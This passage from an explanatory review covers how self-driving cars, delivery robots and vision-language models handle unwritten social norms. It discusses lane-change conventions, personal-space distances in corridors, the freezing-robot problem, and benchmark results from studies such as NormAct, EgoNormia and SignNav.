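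interPlan avoids the problem of frequency by testing only difficult scenes. It doesn't solve the problem of cost, because a car scores 0 both for waiting forever behind an accident and for hitting a pedestrian. The 0.03% also depends on Waymo's criteria for a difficult situation. Plenty of miles that count as ordinary still require drivers to accommodate one another in ways that no marking covers.

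### Driving norms that nobody paints

A broken lane line shows that a driver may move over, but not whether the driver behind will follow the norm of making room. In interPlan's lane-change scenes, some simulated drivers brake as soon as the car starts to enter their lane, while others react only once it is fully in. The planner can't determine in advance which kind it will meet. A version of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) that can change lanes reached the right lane 52% of the time, the best rate among the existing planners. But Hallgarten and colleagues found that some of its collisions happened because it wrongly predicted that a car coming up from behind would brake.

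Most drivers will cross a solid line to get past a stopped van if the road ahead is clear, although the line taken literally means they should stay in their lane. (The later section on written rules covers whether this is legal.) A car that will cross the line may still be unable to finish the maneuver. When Sisask and colleagues' cars tried to pass a vehicle in the CARLA simulator, they sometimes met another one coming toward them. Both braked in time to avoid a collision, but then neither did anything to resolve the standoff. Human drivers usually resolve it when one of them backs up or waves the other through.

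A score based on road markings will penalize good driving when the right behavior breaks the marked rule. Xu and colleagues point out that standard scores heavily penalize a car for going partly off the road, even though this can be a reasonable way to avoid an emergency. Because more than one path can be acceptable, they had expert raters score three possible paths for the same moment from 0 to 10, which makes the raters' judgment part of the specification.

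Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how well simulated cars can learn to fit in with people when given almost no instruction in the norms. The cars had information about nearby road edges, lanes and lines. They earned 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. This reward gives the lines no meaning, so a car could learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

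Cars trained only with copies of themselves collided in 1.0% of test scenes when they drove with those copies. When they drove among replays of human drivers, they collided in 2.7% of scenes and were at fault in 2.1%. Some of the increase comes from the replays, which can't swerve or brake to avoid a car. But the copies had also come to expect certain behavior from one another, which fits the definition of a convention, and people behave differently.

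The researchers then trained a separate network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. They repeated the self-play training with an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = self-play loss + λ × (difference from the imitated driver).

The number λ sets how strongly the car is pulled toward human habits. With this pull, at-fault collisions fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. Using sixty times as much human driving data gave a rate of 0.8%, which is not clearly different. A standard imitation method that used 30 minutes of recordings and no self-play caused collisions in 12.5% of scenes. The cars apparently learned most of their skill from each other and needed human data mainly to learn which of several workable habits to adopt.

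In the videos, the cars trained with human data kept larger gaps, avoided cutting in and gave way at junctions. Comparing the cars' paths with those of the recorded drivers suggests which behavior the road did not determine. Without human data, the cars' positions differed from the human ones by 2.4 meters across the road and 13.3 meters along it. With human data, the differences were 1.3 and 5.6 meters. Most of the difference was in timing, which lane lines don't affect even though they constrain a car's position, because the self-taught cars drove much faster than people do.

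Thirty minutes is very little, but the recorded drivers could not respond to the car, so the result is better evidence that the car fits in with people's habits than that it can negotiate with them. The recordings also came from one company's dataset, and drivers elsewhere may merge and give way differently. In the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, Cornelisse and colleagues found at-fault collision rates of 2.1% to 2.8%.

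A horn is even harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on who is honking and why. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes scenes where the car has to take a horn into account. Adding a language model to IDM raised its progress score in these scenes from 0.50 to 0.56. Another version gave priority to stopping. In other scenes that required some understanding of the situation, this version cut penalties from 0.56 to 0.15, but progress fell from 0.60 to 0.40, and its overall score was lower than plain IDM's.

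## Moving among people where nothing is marked

Unlike a road with a line down the middle, the sixth-floor corridor of the office building has no markings to show the delivery robot which side to keep to, how close to pass or who should wait. The walls determine where the robot can go, but how it should share the space depends on norms that people rarely put into words. The same is true of lobbies and most pavements.

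### Distances and principles

Research on these norms usually starts with the anthropologist Edward Hall, who in the 1960s divided the space around a person into four zones. Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt, in *Embodied social interaction for service robots in hallway environments*, describe them as follows:

- Intimate space reaches 45 cm from the body and is for embracing or whispering.
- Personal space, from 45 cm to 1.2 m, is for family and friends, and for waiting in line.
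- Social space, from 1.2 to 3.5 m, is for business contacts and for strangers at a bus stop or on a beach.
- Public space lies beyond that, as between a speaker and an audience.

Hall said that most of his subjects were healthy business professionals from the northeastern United States, as *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation* points out. Later researchers have replaced his circles with eggs, ellipses and lopsided shapes, and they disagree about whether people want more room in front of them or behind. Nahum, Edan and Oron-Gilad (2026), in *Advancing a taxonomy of proxemics for socially aware robot navigation*, reviewed 39 experiments on the distances people want from robots and concluded that no single shape fits. Thirty took place in laboratories and only two outdoors, so the evidence is thinnest for places like pavements.

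Good behavior around people involves more than keeping the right distance. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) defines a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals while adjusting its behavior to maintain or improve the experience of those around it, and breaks this down into eight principles.

| Principle | What it asks of the robot |
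|---|---|
| Safety | Not to harm people, other robots or the surroundings |
| Comfort | Not to annoy or stress people, for instance by cutting them off |
| Legibility | To move so that others can tell where it is going |
| Politeness | To be considerate, for instance by saying "excuse me" when it must pass close |
| Social competency | To follow local norms, such as which side to pass on |
| Understanding others | To predict what people will do, and notice that two of them are talking before going between them |
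| Proactivity | To take the initiative when both sides are stuck, for instance by offering someone the lift |
| Contextual appropriateness | To weigh the other seven as the situation requires |

Francis and colleagues treat the first seven as things to optimize while the robot pursues its main goal, and the eighth as determining how much weight each gets. A hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor should give politeness less weight than one delivering mail along the same corridor. The robot has to get these weights from something other than the corridor.

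### A robot and a walker in a two-meter corridor

Suppose that the delivery robot is 40 cm wide and meets a person 50 cm wide in a corridor 2 meters wide. If each keeps 20 cm from the wall, the gap between them is

2.0 − 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.7 m.

The robot therefore can't stay out of the person's personal space, which would require a gap of 1.2 meters and a corridor 2.5 meters wide. Even the 0.7-meter gap depends on the person. If they keep to the middle of the corridor, it shrinks to 15 cm, well inside intimate space.

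An experiment gives some idea of how this would feel. Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, had 32 people walk along taped lines in a 2.2-meter corridor while a humanoid robot drove past them. The participants rated their comfort from 1 to 7, and this curve fitted the ratings well:

comfort = 1 + 5.71 × (1 − exp(−d²/2σ²)).

Here d is the distance between the centers of the person and the robot, and σ sets how quickly comfort rises with distance. σ was about 44 cm when the robot came closer with each trial and 34 cm when it stayed farther away with each trial, so people's comfort depended partly on what they had just experienced. With σ at the midpoint, 39 cm, the curve gives a comfort of about 6.6 for the 70 cm gap and 5.0 for the 15 cm gap. These figures are rough because the delivery robot is a different machine from the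 one in the trials.

A rating of 6 corresponds to a gap of about 36 cm, which is also inside Hall's intimate zone. People apparently tolerate something passing this close for a second or two, though the same distance would bother them in a conversation. A robot that treated Hall's zones as fixed limits would stay out of corridors where people would be happy to pass it.

Pacchierotti and colleagues built a robot for corridors of this width. When it detects someone 6 meters ahead, it steers to the right. The robot moves at 0.6 m/s and the person walks toward it at about 1.0 m/s, so they meet after about 3.75 seconds, when the robot has gone about 2.25 meters. Hall's social zone would suggest turning at about 3 meters, but turning earlier also shows the person that the robot has detected them. Most people then instinctively moved to their own right. If there is too little room, the robot goes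 as far to the right as it can and, if necessary, waits by the wall.

The robot's rules could produce odd behavior. When a man crossed in front of it to enter his office, it stopped because passing him on the left would have broken the convention. It also stopped 2.5 meters from a paper bin in the middle of the corridor, in case the bin was a person it had failed to recognize.

The width of a space changes what is polite. In an example from Francis and colleagues, a robot keeps its distance from people until the corridor narrows, then calls out as it passes close to someone. In the lift, both accept a smaller distance. Passing someone at 70 cm is considerate in a two-meter corridor but strange in an empty lobby. The robot can measure the width, but it needs prior information about how width affects politeness.

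### Why a cautious robot freezes

Now suppose two people are walking toward the robot side by side, 20 cm apart, in the middle of the corridor. They take up 1.2 meters and leave 40 cm on each side, exactly the robot's width. A planner that predicts both will keep walking straight will find no safe path and stop the robot.

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the freezing-robot problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements. They concluded that errors and uncertainty in predicting individuals do little to cause it. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that even a robot with perfect predictions of where everyone was going would take an extreme detour or stop unless it also accounted for people making room. In the corridor,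 one of the two walkers would probably drop behind the other if the robot kept coming. The planner therefore has to predict the robot's path and the walkers' paths together, since each depends on the other.

A robot that assumes people won't cooperate with it gets stuck, while one that assumes too much cooperation will drive at people until they move. The corridor doesn't show how much cooperation it is fair to expect.

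### Costs, demonstrations and language models

The oldest way to give a robot such norms is for engineers to write them as costs. Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*, set out a general form, which reduces to

cost = λ₁ × (distance from the goal) + λ₂ × (collision risk) + λ₃ × (intrusion on people).

The robot takes the path with the lowest cost. The λs are the weights the eighth principle refers to, and here an engineer chooses them. The method is fast and easy to inspect, but Song, Le and colleagues (2026) object in *HUMAIN* that it takes a lot of tuning and usually reduces people to points or moving circles. A circle leaves out the turn of the hips that shows someone is about to change direction, and it is the same for a person on a ladder as for a person on the floor.

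Song and colleagues instead have a robot learn from demonstrations. They train a large "teacher" network to reproduce recorded paths from camera images, the robot's own movements and the positions of people's heads, torsos, arms and legs. A smaller "student" network, which gets only images and a goal, is then trained to match both the recorded path and the teacher's internal representation of the scene. The student therefore has to learn to extract the information in people's posture from the images. Its predictions were on average 29.8% better than those of earlier methods at matching recorded paths. Because the robot learns to reproduce those paths, it can be only as considerate as the demonstrations.

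A third way is to ask a vision-language model, which has already absorbed a great deal about how people behave. Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, put one on a four-legged Spot robot. Their system works in five steps:

1. It detects people in the camera image and uses a laser scanner to work out where they are.
2. It predicts 20 possible movements for them over the next 2.4 seconds and adds these to a map of obstacles.
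3. It plans several routes to the goal. An ordinary planner returns only the shortest, so this one also routes the robot through scattered intermediate points, then keeps three to six clearly different paths.
4. It draws the paths on the camera image with numbers. The vision-language model describes each one in a sentence, picks one and gives a reason.
5. By then the robot has moved, so the system follows whichever current path is closest to the chosen one. A separate controller handles speed and keeps the robot from bumping into anyone.

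GPT-4o chose paths well but was too slow, so Fang and colleagues used its choices to train a much smaller model. They had GPT-4o choose paths in 4,851 images from SCAND, a set of recordings of robots that people steered around a university campus. The robot therefore learned how to behave around people mainly from another AI model's judgment of what most people would do.

They tested the system in four staged scenes, three times each, against five other methods. The table gives the average seconds the robot spent where it should not have gone, such as between a photographer and the person posing. It includes two of the other methods, a planner that predicts how groups will move and ViNT, a network trained on several sets of robot recordings, including SCAND.

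| Scene | What the robot should do | Fang and colleagues | Group planner | ViNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person on a ladder wiping a glass wall | Take a wide detour in case of a fall | 0 | 8.4 | 12.3 |
| Two people talking as they walk, one walking alone | Not go between the pair | 0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Two people taking photographs | Not cross the line of sight | 0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Line at a vending machine | Not cut in | 0 | 20.3 | 0 |

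ViNT's score of zero at the vending machine is misleading because it got stuck against a wall. In the talking scene, two other methods also scored zero but did not reach the goal within 90 seconds. A robot that isn't moving doesn't intrude on anyone, so these scores mean little without the travel times. The new system took about 28.5 seconds in each of the first two scenes, while the other methods that reached the goal took between 29 and 68 seconds.

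The ladder scene is the best evidence that the language model contributed something, since nothing about the shape of a ladder shows that a person might fall off it. Elsewhere, much of the good behavior came from the geometry. In a separate test on ten scenes, 39% of the planner's paths cut through a group when it didn't predict people's movements, and only 9% did when it predicted them for the full 2.4 seconds, so most of the rude paths were gone before the language model could have evaluated them.

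Three trials per scene is very few, and the researchers decided in advance what counted as correct. The model also receives only the current camera frame. Fang and colleagues note that it can therefore miss a long line that continues outside the picture, and that several activities at once may confuse it.

### How well models understand these scenes

*SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this understanding more directly, with 4,968 multiple-choice questions on 60 short clips of crowded scenes from SCAND. The questions asked where people were, how they were moving and whether they were interacting with the robot. At least five people answered the questions on each clip, and an answer's score is the share of them who gave it. If three of five people say that a pedestrian is blocking the robot, "yes" scores 0.6 and "no" scores 0.4.

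| | All questions | Position | Movement | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's most common answer | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini, the best model overall | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Average person | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

The rules used only the pedestrians' estimated positions, yet they beat every model, including on the social questions. The best model did slightly better than the average person. Even the most common answer scores only 0.74, so people must disagree a good deal about what is happening in these scenes, and a robot can't match all of them. Current models are much stronger than the ones tested and may now do as well as the rules, but people will still disagree about the scenes.

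GPT-4o's score of 0.47 on social questions raises doubts about the training data that Fang and colleagues used it to produce. But choosing between a few paths already drawn on an image is an easier task, and their robot behaved well.

The wording of a prompt matters too. Xiao and Yamasaki (2026), in *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to choose the robot's action in 60 scenes. With a plain description of the job, it chose correctly in 50%. When they also told it to explain its reasoning and "perform competitively against humans", it reached 63%. That is a difference of eight scenes, so some of it could be chance, but the added sentence contains no information about manners. (The next section covers tests such as NormAct, which examine whether models act on what a scene implies.)

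### What happens on real pavements

Outside such experiments, delivery robots have drawn complaints. McClure (2026), in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, says they too often don't understand the rules of the road or the pavement.

The most serious conflicts happen at the ramps at crossings. Haben Girma (2020), a disability rights lawyer, quotes Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user whose complaint led the University of Pittsburgh to pause its robot tests. Ackerman was crossing a four-lane street when she found a robot on the ramp she needed. Afraid to stay in the road, she forced her chair up the kerb beside the ramp, which jolted her painfully and could have left her stuck halfway. A person standing there would probably have seen her and stepped aside.

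Robots and wheelchair users compete for ramps because both have wheels. Streetsblog USA (2022) describes trials in which cracked pavements, overgrown bushes and badly parked cars kept robots out of one Pittsburgh neighborhood. Narrow or broken pavements therefore push robots and wheelchair users into the few places that either can use. Robots could also help blind people. Gioino (2026), in *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes*, reports that Coco will send the BlindSquare app information on obstacles its robots find.

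It is hard to say how often things go wrong. Coco runs 50 to 100 robots in Santa Monica, California, and the city's program manager called complaints "pretty infrequent" in Maylin Tu's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (Next City, 2026). But the magazine Policy Options cites a study that recorded 40 dangerous near-misses between pedestrians and delivery robots in five days on an Arizona campus in 2021, most of them the robots' fault. Both accounts can be true, because the robots and places differ and few people report a near-miss to the city.

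### Who adapts to whom

A low number of complaints may also mean that people are solving the robots' problems for them. In *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) studied video recordings of delivery robots and argue that people on the street in effect grant the robots passage. This mostly goes unnoticed because the most common responses are brief or amount to virtually ignoring the robot. In examples from the study given by the University of Nottingham, people stepped aside or slowed down to stay behind a robot, and a window cleaner stopped work to let one past, then tapped it with his foot when it slowed.

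The same thing happens in experiments. In Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt's *Evaluation of Passing Distance for Social Robots*, ten people met a robot in a 2.5-meter corridor. The robot worked out how far to move sideways as

sideways movement = desired gap + half its width − distance the person is already off its line.

A robot 40 cm wide with a desired gap of 40 cm moves 60 cm to the side if a person is walking straight at it, and doesn't move if the person has already moved 60 cm to the side. The final gap is the same either way, so a score based on the gap can't show who made room. Participants could tell, though. When the desired gap was small, the robot often hardly moved, and some of them said it was just going its own way. The largest gap, 40 cm, got the best average rating (4.25 out of 5), although one person felt the robot was paying him too much attention.

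This objection is strong against any claim that arriving on time without hitting anyone shows a robot has learned pavement manners. Cheon and Shin's robots in Seoul did both mostly because people let them through. The objection is weaker against the results of Fang and colleagues, who told the people in their scenes where to stand or walk, so those people had little opportunity to accommodate the robot.

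People also make room for each other constantly, and the freezing-robot problem shows that no robot can get through a dense crowd without help. The window cleaner lost a few seconds. But a robot seems unacceptable if it depends on help from people who can't give it, as Ackerman couldn't. A fair test would record how far people had to move and how long they waited, as well as the robot's own performance. It would also include people who use wheelchairs or can't see the robot coming.

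People who make way for a robot can also distort what it learns. If they always step aside, recordings of successful trips will show that driving straight ahead works. A robot trained on these recordings may learn that people give way to robots, even though people may not think they should have to.

### One norm for many places

Pacchierotti and colleagues point out that people keep less distance from each other in Saudi Arabia and Japan than in the United States and the Netherlands. They add that people pass on the left in corridors in Japan, Britain and Australia, and on the right in most other countries. The choice of side is purely a convention, as Francis and colleagues note of driving on the left or the right.

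Mixing data from different places can therefore produce a norm that suits none of them. Networks like Song and colleagues' learn by minimizing the squared difference between their path and the recorded one, so the best prediction is the average of the recorded paths. Suppose a robot passes someone by moving 50 cm to the right in half the recordings and 50 cm to the left in the other half. Unless the images show which country the robot is in, the best prediction is 0 cm, which sends the robot straight at the person.

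Using data from only one place avoids this but generalizes poorly. Munje and colleagues and Fang and colleagues both relied on SCAND, which comes from a university campus. Students walking between lectures may behave differently from people outside a hospital or a primary school. Even when a daycare center and an office have the same layout, Francis and colleagues suggest that a robot should drive more slowly in the daycare center.

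A designer can easily state some of these differences, such as which side to pass on. Others appear within a few kilometers, such as how much room people expect in one district of Seoul compared with another, and the robot would have to learn these on the spot by watching how local people treat each other. How they treat the robot is a less reliable guide, because they may only be getting out of its way.

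## Tests of whether AI models notice and follow what a scene implies

A visitor is helping a friend look for his ball and sees it through an open bedroom door. Most visitors would tell the friend where it is, or ask before going in. To do the same, a robot has to get through four steps:

1. See the cue, which is that the room with the ball in it is a bedroom.
2. Recognize that this matters when fetching a ball.
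3. Know the norm that guests don't enter a bedroom without permission.
4. Act on the norm and still help to find the ball, instead of giving up the search.

A robot that walks straight in may have failed at any of these steps, and the remedy depends on which one. A better camera won't help a robot that detected the bed but didn't take it into account.

Getting the norm right is probably the easiest step for current models. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tested five models with questions about norms. GPT-4o was right 98.75% of the time when the situation was described in text and 92.5% of the time when it was shown in a picture. Even the weakest model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 92% and 77%. But a question about norms reveals that a norm is at stake, and a robot fetching a ball gets no such hint. Chuang and colleagues' test with the purse on the chair also gave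 this hint, because it asked for exceptions.

### Reaching the goal and breaking the norm

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests models in 550 simulated scenes where they can reach an ordinary goal with or without breaking an unstated norm. The search for the ball is one of eleven types of task, with 50 scenes each. In others, the model has to reach a bin on the far side of a road, pick up a toy where people are queueing, mop a floor, or ask for directions when two people are talking and a third is free.

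The model receives a first-person picture, a copy with the objects numbered, a list of the visible objects, and the goal. It replies with a sequence of actions from a fixed list, such as moving to an object, knocking on a door or speaking to someone. The simulator carries out these actions and returns a new picture, for at most three rounds. Two separate checks then determine whether the model reached the goal and whether it followed the norm along the way. Only actions count, so a model that writes about being polite and then cuts the queue fails.

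The researchers ran every scene with three versions of the instruction. The first gave only the goal. The second added a reminder of the general category, such as "Please follow traffic rules." The third added the exact rule, such as "Remember to use the crosswalk when crossing the road." They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 1,650 trials in total for each version.

| | Goal only | Category reminder | Exact rule |
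|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the norm | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |
| Followed the norm and reached the goal | 20.3% | 34.5% | 50.6% |

Given only the goal, the models reached it in 67.4% of trials. The most common outcome, in 779 trials, was to reach the goal but break the norm. A reminder to follow traffic rules improved the results. It didn't state any particular rule, so the improvement suggests that the models already had relevant knowledge and hadn't used it. Even when given the exact rule, in about half of the trials they failed to both reach the goal and follow the norm.

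The results for individual tasks suggest different reasons for failure. This table shows how often the models followed the norm in six of them.

| Norm | Goal only | Category reminder | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the bowl after eating | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Put the mop back after use | 0.0% | 10.7% | 50.0% |
| Stay out of the bedroom | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Join the queue at the back | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
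| Cross the road at the crossing | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |
| Don't interrupt a conversation | 68.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% |

The bowl and the mop need attention only after the model has eaten the bread or cleaned the floor. The model itself decides after each round whether it has finished, so a model that stops once the floor is clean will leave the mop out. This may explain the two scores of zero.

Stating the rule made almost no difference in the road scene, so ignorance of the rule can't be the main problem. The models may have had trouble locating the crossing. The available actions may also have made the crossing awkward to use, since they included a command for moving to an object but none for following a route.

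The conversation task shows that a model can follow a norm by giving up on its goal. When given the exact rule, the models followed the norm more often, but the share of trials in which they also reached the goal fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. In half of the trials, they interrupted nobody but apparently didn't ask anyone for directions either.

Zhao and colleagues also had another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, label the main cause of each failure. Failures to infer the norm fell from 47.3% of all trials when models were given only the goal to 12.5% when they were given the exact rule. Failures to balance the norm with the goal rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. The labels are rough. One of the researchers, who could see the labels, checked 120 of them and agreed with 97. The label for failing to infer the norm also doesn't distinguish lack of knowledge of the norm from failure to recognize that it applies.

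### Describing the scene or supplying norms

A further experiment comes closer to separating those two problems. Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help with the same 550 scenes. In one version, software searched NormBank, a collection of about 150,000 social norms, and added the five entries that seemed most relevant. In another, the researchers described the relevant facts in writing without stating the rule. For the road, the description mentioned a marked crossing between the robot and its destination.

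| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five retrieved norms | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Category reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Hint from a small trained model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| Description of relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

One way to compare these is to ask how much of the gap between no help and the exact rule each kind of help closes:

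share of gap closed = (score with help − score without) / (score with exact rule − score without).

The description closes about 93% of the gap in following the norm ((67.1 − 21.6) / (70.4 − 21.6) = 45.5 / 48.8), while the retrieved norms close about 6% (2.9 / 48.8). The description closes about 77% of the gap in both following the norm and reaching the goal ((50.2 − 19.5) / (59.6 − 19.5) = 30.7 / 40.1). This share is lower partly because the model reached 67.5% of its goals with the description, compared with 74.9% with the exact rule.

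These numbers appear to show that Gemini 3 Pro can work out the norm from the facts but has difficulty getting the facts. However, a person chose which facts to describe, and that choice conveys part of the norm. A street scene contains many things, so a model given a description that mentions the crossing hardly needs to work out that the crossing matters. Some descriptions reveal more. The mop description mentions that the mop has a storage place and will be out of it after use. The bedroom description includes the instruction to "consider whether you should enter", which nearly states the norm.

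So the 93% combines the benefits of seeing the cue and of being told that it matters. The second benefit is probably larger, since the model had a list of visible objects in every version. A fairer test would describe everything in view neutrally and leave the model to pick out what is relevant.

The result for retrieved norms is also less conclusive than it looks. Nobody checked whether the five entries suited the scene, so they may have failed to help because the search was poor.

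A small trained model can write the hint, so a person doesn't have to choose the facts for each scene. Zhao and colleagues trained such a model, NormPredictor, on 1,100 computer-generated pictures with text about the norm in each. In the test, it received only the picture and the goal, and wrote a hint for Gemini 3 Pro. These hints closed about 59% of the gap in following the norm. When the researchers withheld the picture from NormPredictor, Gemini 3 Pro both met the goal and followed the norm in only 15.8% of scenes, so the hints did depend on what was in view. The training pictures covered the same eleven types of task as the test, so NormPredictor had few norms to choose between. Even so, it named the right one in only 67.3% of scenes, and in 34% of those with a queue.

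*NormViz* (2026), which covers norms in 16 countries, also suggests that some models have trouble using what is in a picture. On one measure of accuracy, a small model, InternVL 2B, scored 13.4% when given only pictures, 19.8% when given pictures with written descriptions, and 33.7% when given only the descriptions. The pictures apparently made it harder for the model to use the descriptions. This may not hold for the largest models.

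### When more than one norm applies

In most NormAct scenes, one norm applies and the difficulty is noticing it. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests cases where norms conflict, using 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos of everyday activities. The model has to choose both the best action and the best reason for it. In one video, a hiker's partner is stuck in mud. Keeping a distance would be safe and stepping in would be helpful, but the best answer is to get to dry ground first and help from there.

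People got both right 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7%, and most models scored below 40%. On a smaller, verified set of 200 questions, the best score was 65%. All of these models are now old. The way the researchers built the test also raised the human score. Two people checked each question, the researchers settled any disagreements, and a filter removed questions that a model could answer without the video. The gap between people and models is therefore probably wider than in a random sample of everyday situations.

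Rezaei and colleagues attribute more than 70% of the models' errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25% to perception. Zhao and colleagues conclude that identifying the relevant evidence is harder than having the general knowledge. These findings seem contradictory because the two tests measure different things. EgoNormia explicitly requires models to identify the most appropriate action, so they don't have to recognize for themselves that norms matter. They mostly have to understand the situation and decide which norm takes priority.

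The studies also found different effects from retrieval. When Rezaei and colleagues gave a model material retrieved from EgoNormia itself, the model's results improved by 10% on unseen questions and nearly doubled on videos of robots. Material drawn from specific situations may be easier to apply than entries from a general list of norms.

*NoRA* (2026) argues that multiple-choice questions reveal too little about how a model judges actions in a situation. *EgoGapBench* (2026) added an extra option to 543 EgoNormia questions, describing an action that somebody in the video was performing. Models often chose it, and their accuracy fell. Adding a random action did not have this effect. The models apparently tended to choose what was happening in the scene, even when it wasn't what the person wearing the camera should do. A robot with this tendency might copy a cook who walks through a door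 marked "staff only".

### Reading and following signs

Signs ought to be easier for AI models to notice and follow than unmarked norms because someone put them up to be read. *Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* (Chandaka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ReasonNav, a robot that looks for a numbered room in an unfamiliar building. It keeps a map of the doors, signs and people it has detected. A vision-language model, GPT-4.1, chooses which to visit next, and the robot then reads the sign or asks the person for directions.

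In two university buildings, the robot found the room within 15 minutes in 7 of 12 trials. When the researchers removed signs and people from its map, it succeeded in 1 of 12. In a simulated hospital the difference was much smaller, with 8 successes in 14 trials using signs and people and 6 without them. The trials in real buildings included one or two actors stationed to give directions, so the improvement can't be credited to signs alone. The most common problem in those buildings was faulty detection, as the robot often mistook posters for signs or room labels and wasted time reading them.

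In *SignNav*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot can follow a sign that has already been found. They added arrows to 3D scans of large buildings and trained a model to choose small movements based on pictures of a building. At each step, the model also received a close-up of any visible arrow that pointed toward its destination. In buildings it hadn't seen before, it reached the destination in 80% of trials. A general vision-language model that chose the movements directly succeeded in 30%, and a set of hand-written rules in 67%. The general model didn't have to find the arrow, read any words or decide whether the arrow was relevant, so its difficulty was in converting the arrow into steps and turns.

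Miki, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild*, avoided this difficulty by not asking the language model for movements at all. Every ten seconds, the model on their four-legged robot lists what is in view and gives each item a risk from 0 to 1. Separate software works out where the items are in the image and calculates the risk at each point:

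risk = Σ (risk of item) × (probability that the point belongs to it).

If a path has a risk of 0.1 and grass 0.5, a point that is 80% likely to be path and 20% likely to be grass gets a risk of 0.18. A controller trained in simulation then steers around the riskier areas.

The robot left a gravel path when a sign warned of road work and told walkers to keep off, and returned after a second sign marked the end of the work. The researchers ran this course once for each method they compared. When they put a "do not step here" sign on a wooden pallet, the robot walked on the grass, and when they put the same sign and a mine warning on the grass, it walked only on the pallet. They found that the system needed notes from earlier pictures, because without them the risk values returned to normal once the sign was out of view.

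To find out how much the robot depended on explicit instructions, Miki and colleagues edited 12 photographs of signs. They erased instructions such as "do not step here" and left only general words such as "danger" or "warning". They then measured how well the model's risk map overlapped with the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. The score for Gemini 3.5 Flash fell only from 0.904 to 0.841, so the model could infer much of what to avoid from the general warning and from nearby objects such as construction barriers. But this was a test on images, and the robot never walked through the edited scenes. The prompt also told the model to follow any sign in the picture. (A later section discusses what happens when a sign is false.)

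Smaller models could often read the words on a sign but didn't connect them with the right object, such as the pallet. Gemma 3 4B scored 0.837 on pictures of ordinary terrain, almost as high as the best model's 0.853. On the original sign photographs, it scored 0.521, compared with 0.912 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

All three systems had help recognizing that signs matter. Chandaka and colleagues' robot looks specifically for signs, and its prompt prioritizes their directions over exploring nearby. Sun and colleagues' model receives only relevant arrows. Miki and colleagues' robot stops whenever a separate detector finds a sign, and sends the language model a close-up. These experiments are therefore better evidence that robots can use signs than that they would notice them unprompted.

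Miki and colleagues' robot also went on two hikes in the Swiss Alps, of 10.1 and 2.4 kilometers, which tested it for much longer than NormAct's three rounds. People had to intervene five times. One was at a gate the robot couldn't fit through, and the researchers blame the other four mainly on the software that locates items in the image. In one case, the language model correctly labeled a fence as high risk, but the location software missed it and the robot walked into it. A simulator that supplies a numbered list of objects removes most such errors, so NormAct scores may overstate how well the same models would do on a real robot.

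### Norms that the researchers chose

Every score for following a norm also depends on what the researchers count as following it. In NormAct's bedroom scenes, a model fails if it enters the bedroom or picks anything up. Taking a drink at a friend's house also counts as a violation. The published rules make no exception for when the friend has given permission or offered the drink. Under rules like these, the train passenger described in an earlier section would fail for drinking his neighbor's water even after she offered it.

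Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their norms are not universal, and models' accuracy in *NormViz* varied by country. A low score could therefore mean that a model follows a different custom. This explanation is implausible for cutting a queue, but more plausible for washing a bowl immediately after eating.

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models than Zhao and colleagues did, and used arbitrary norms instead. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café, where six to ten agents follow a norm that nobody explains. The norm might be to leave by a particular door or to queue in a zigzag. An agent that breaks it gets a red X that everybody can see. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm, and then has to complete new tasks without breaking it, although the shortest route always does.

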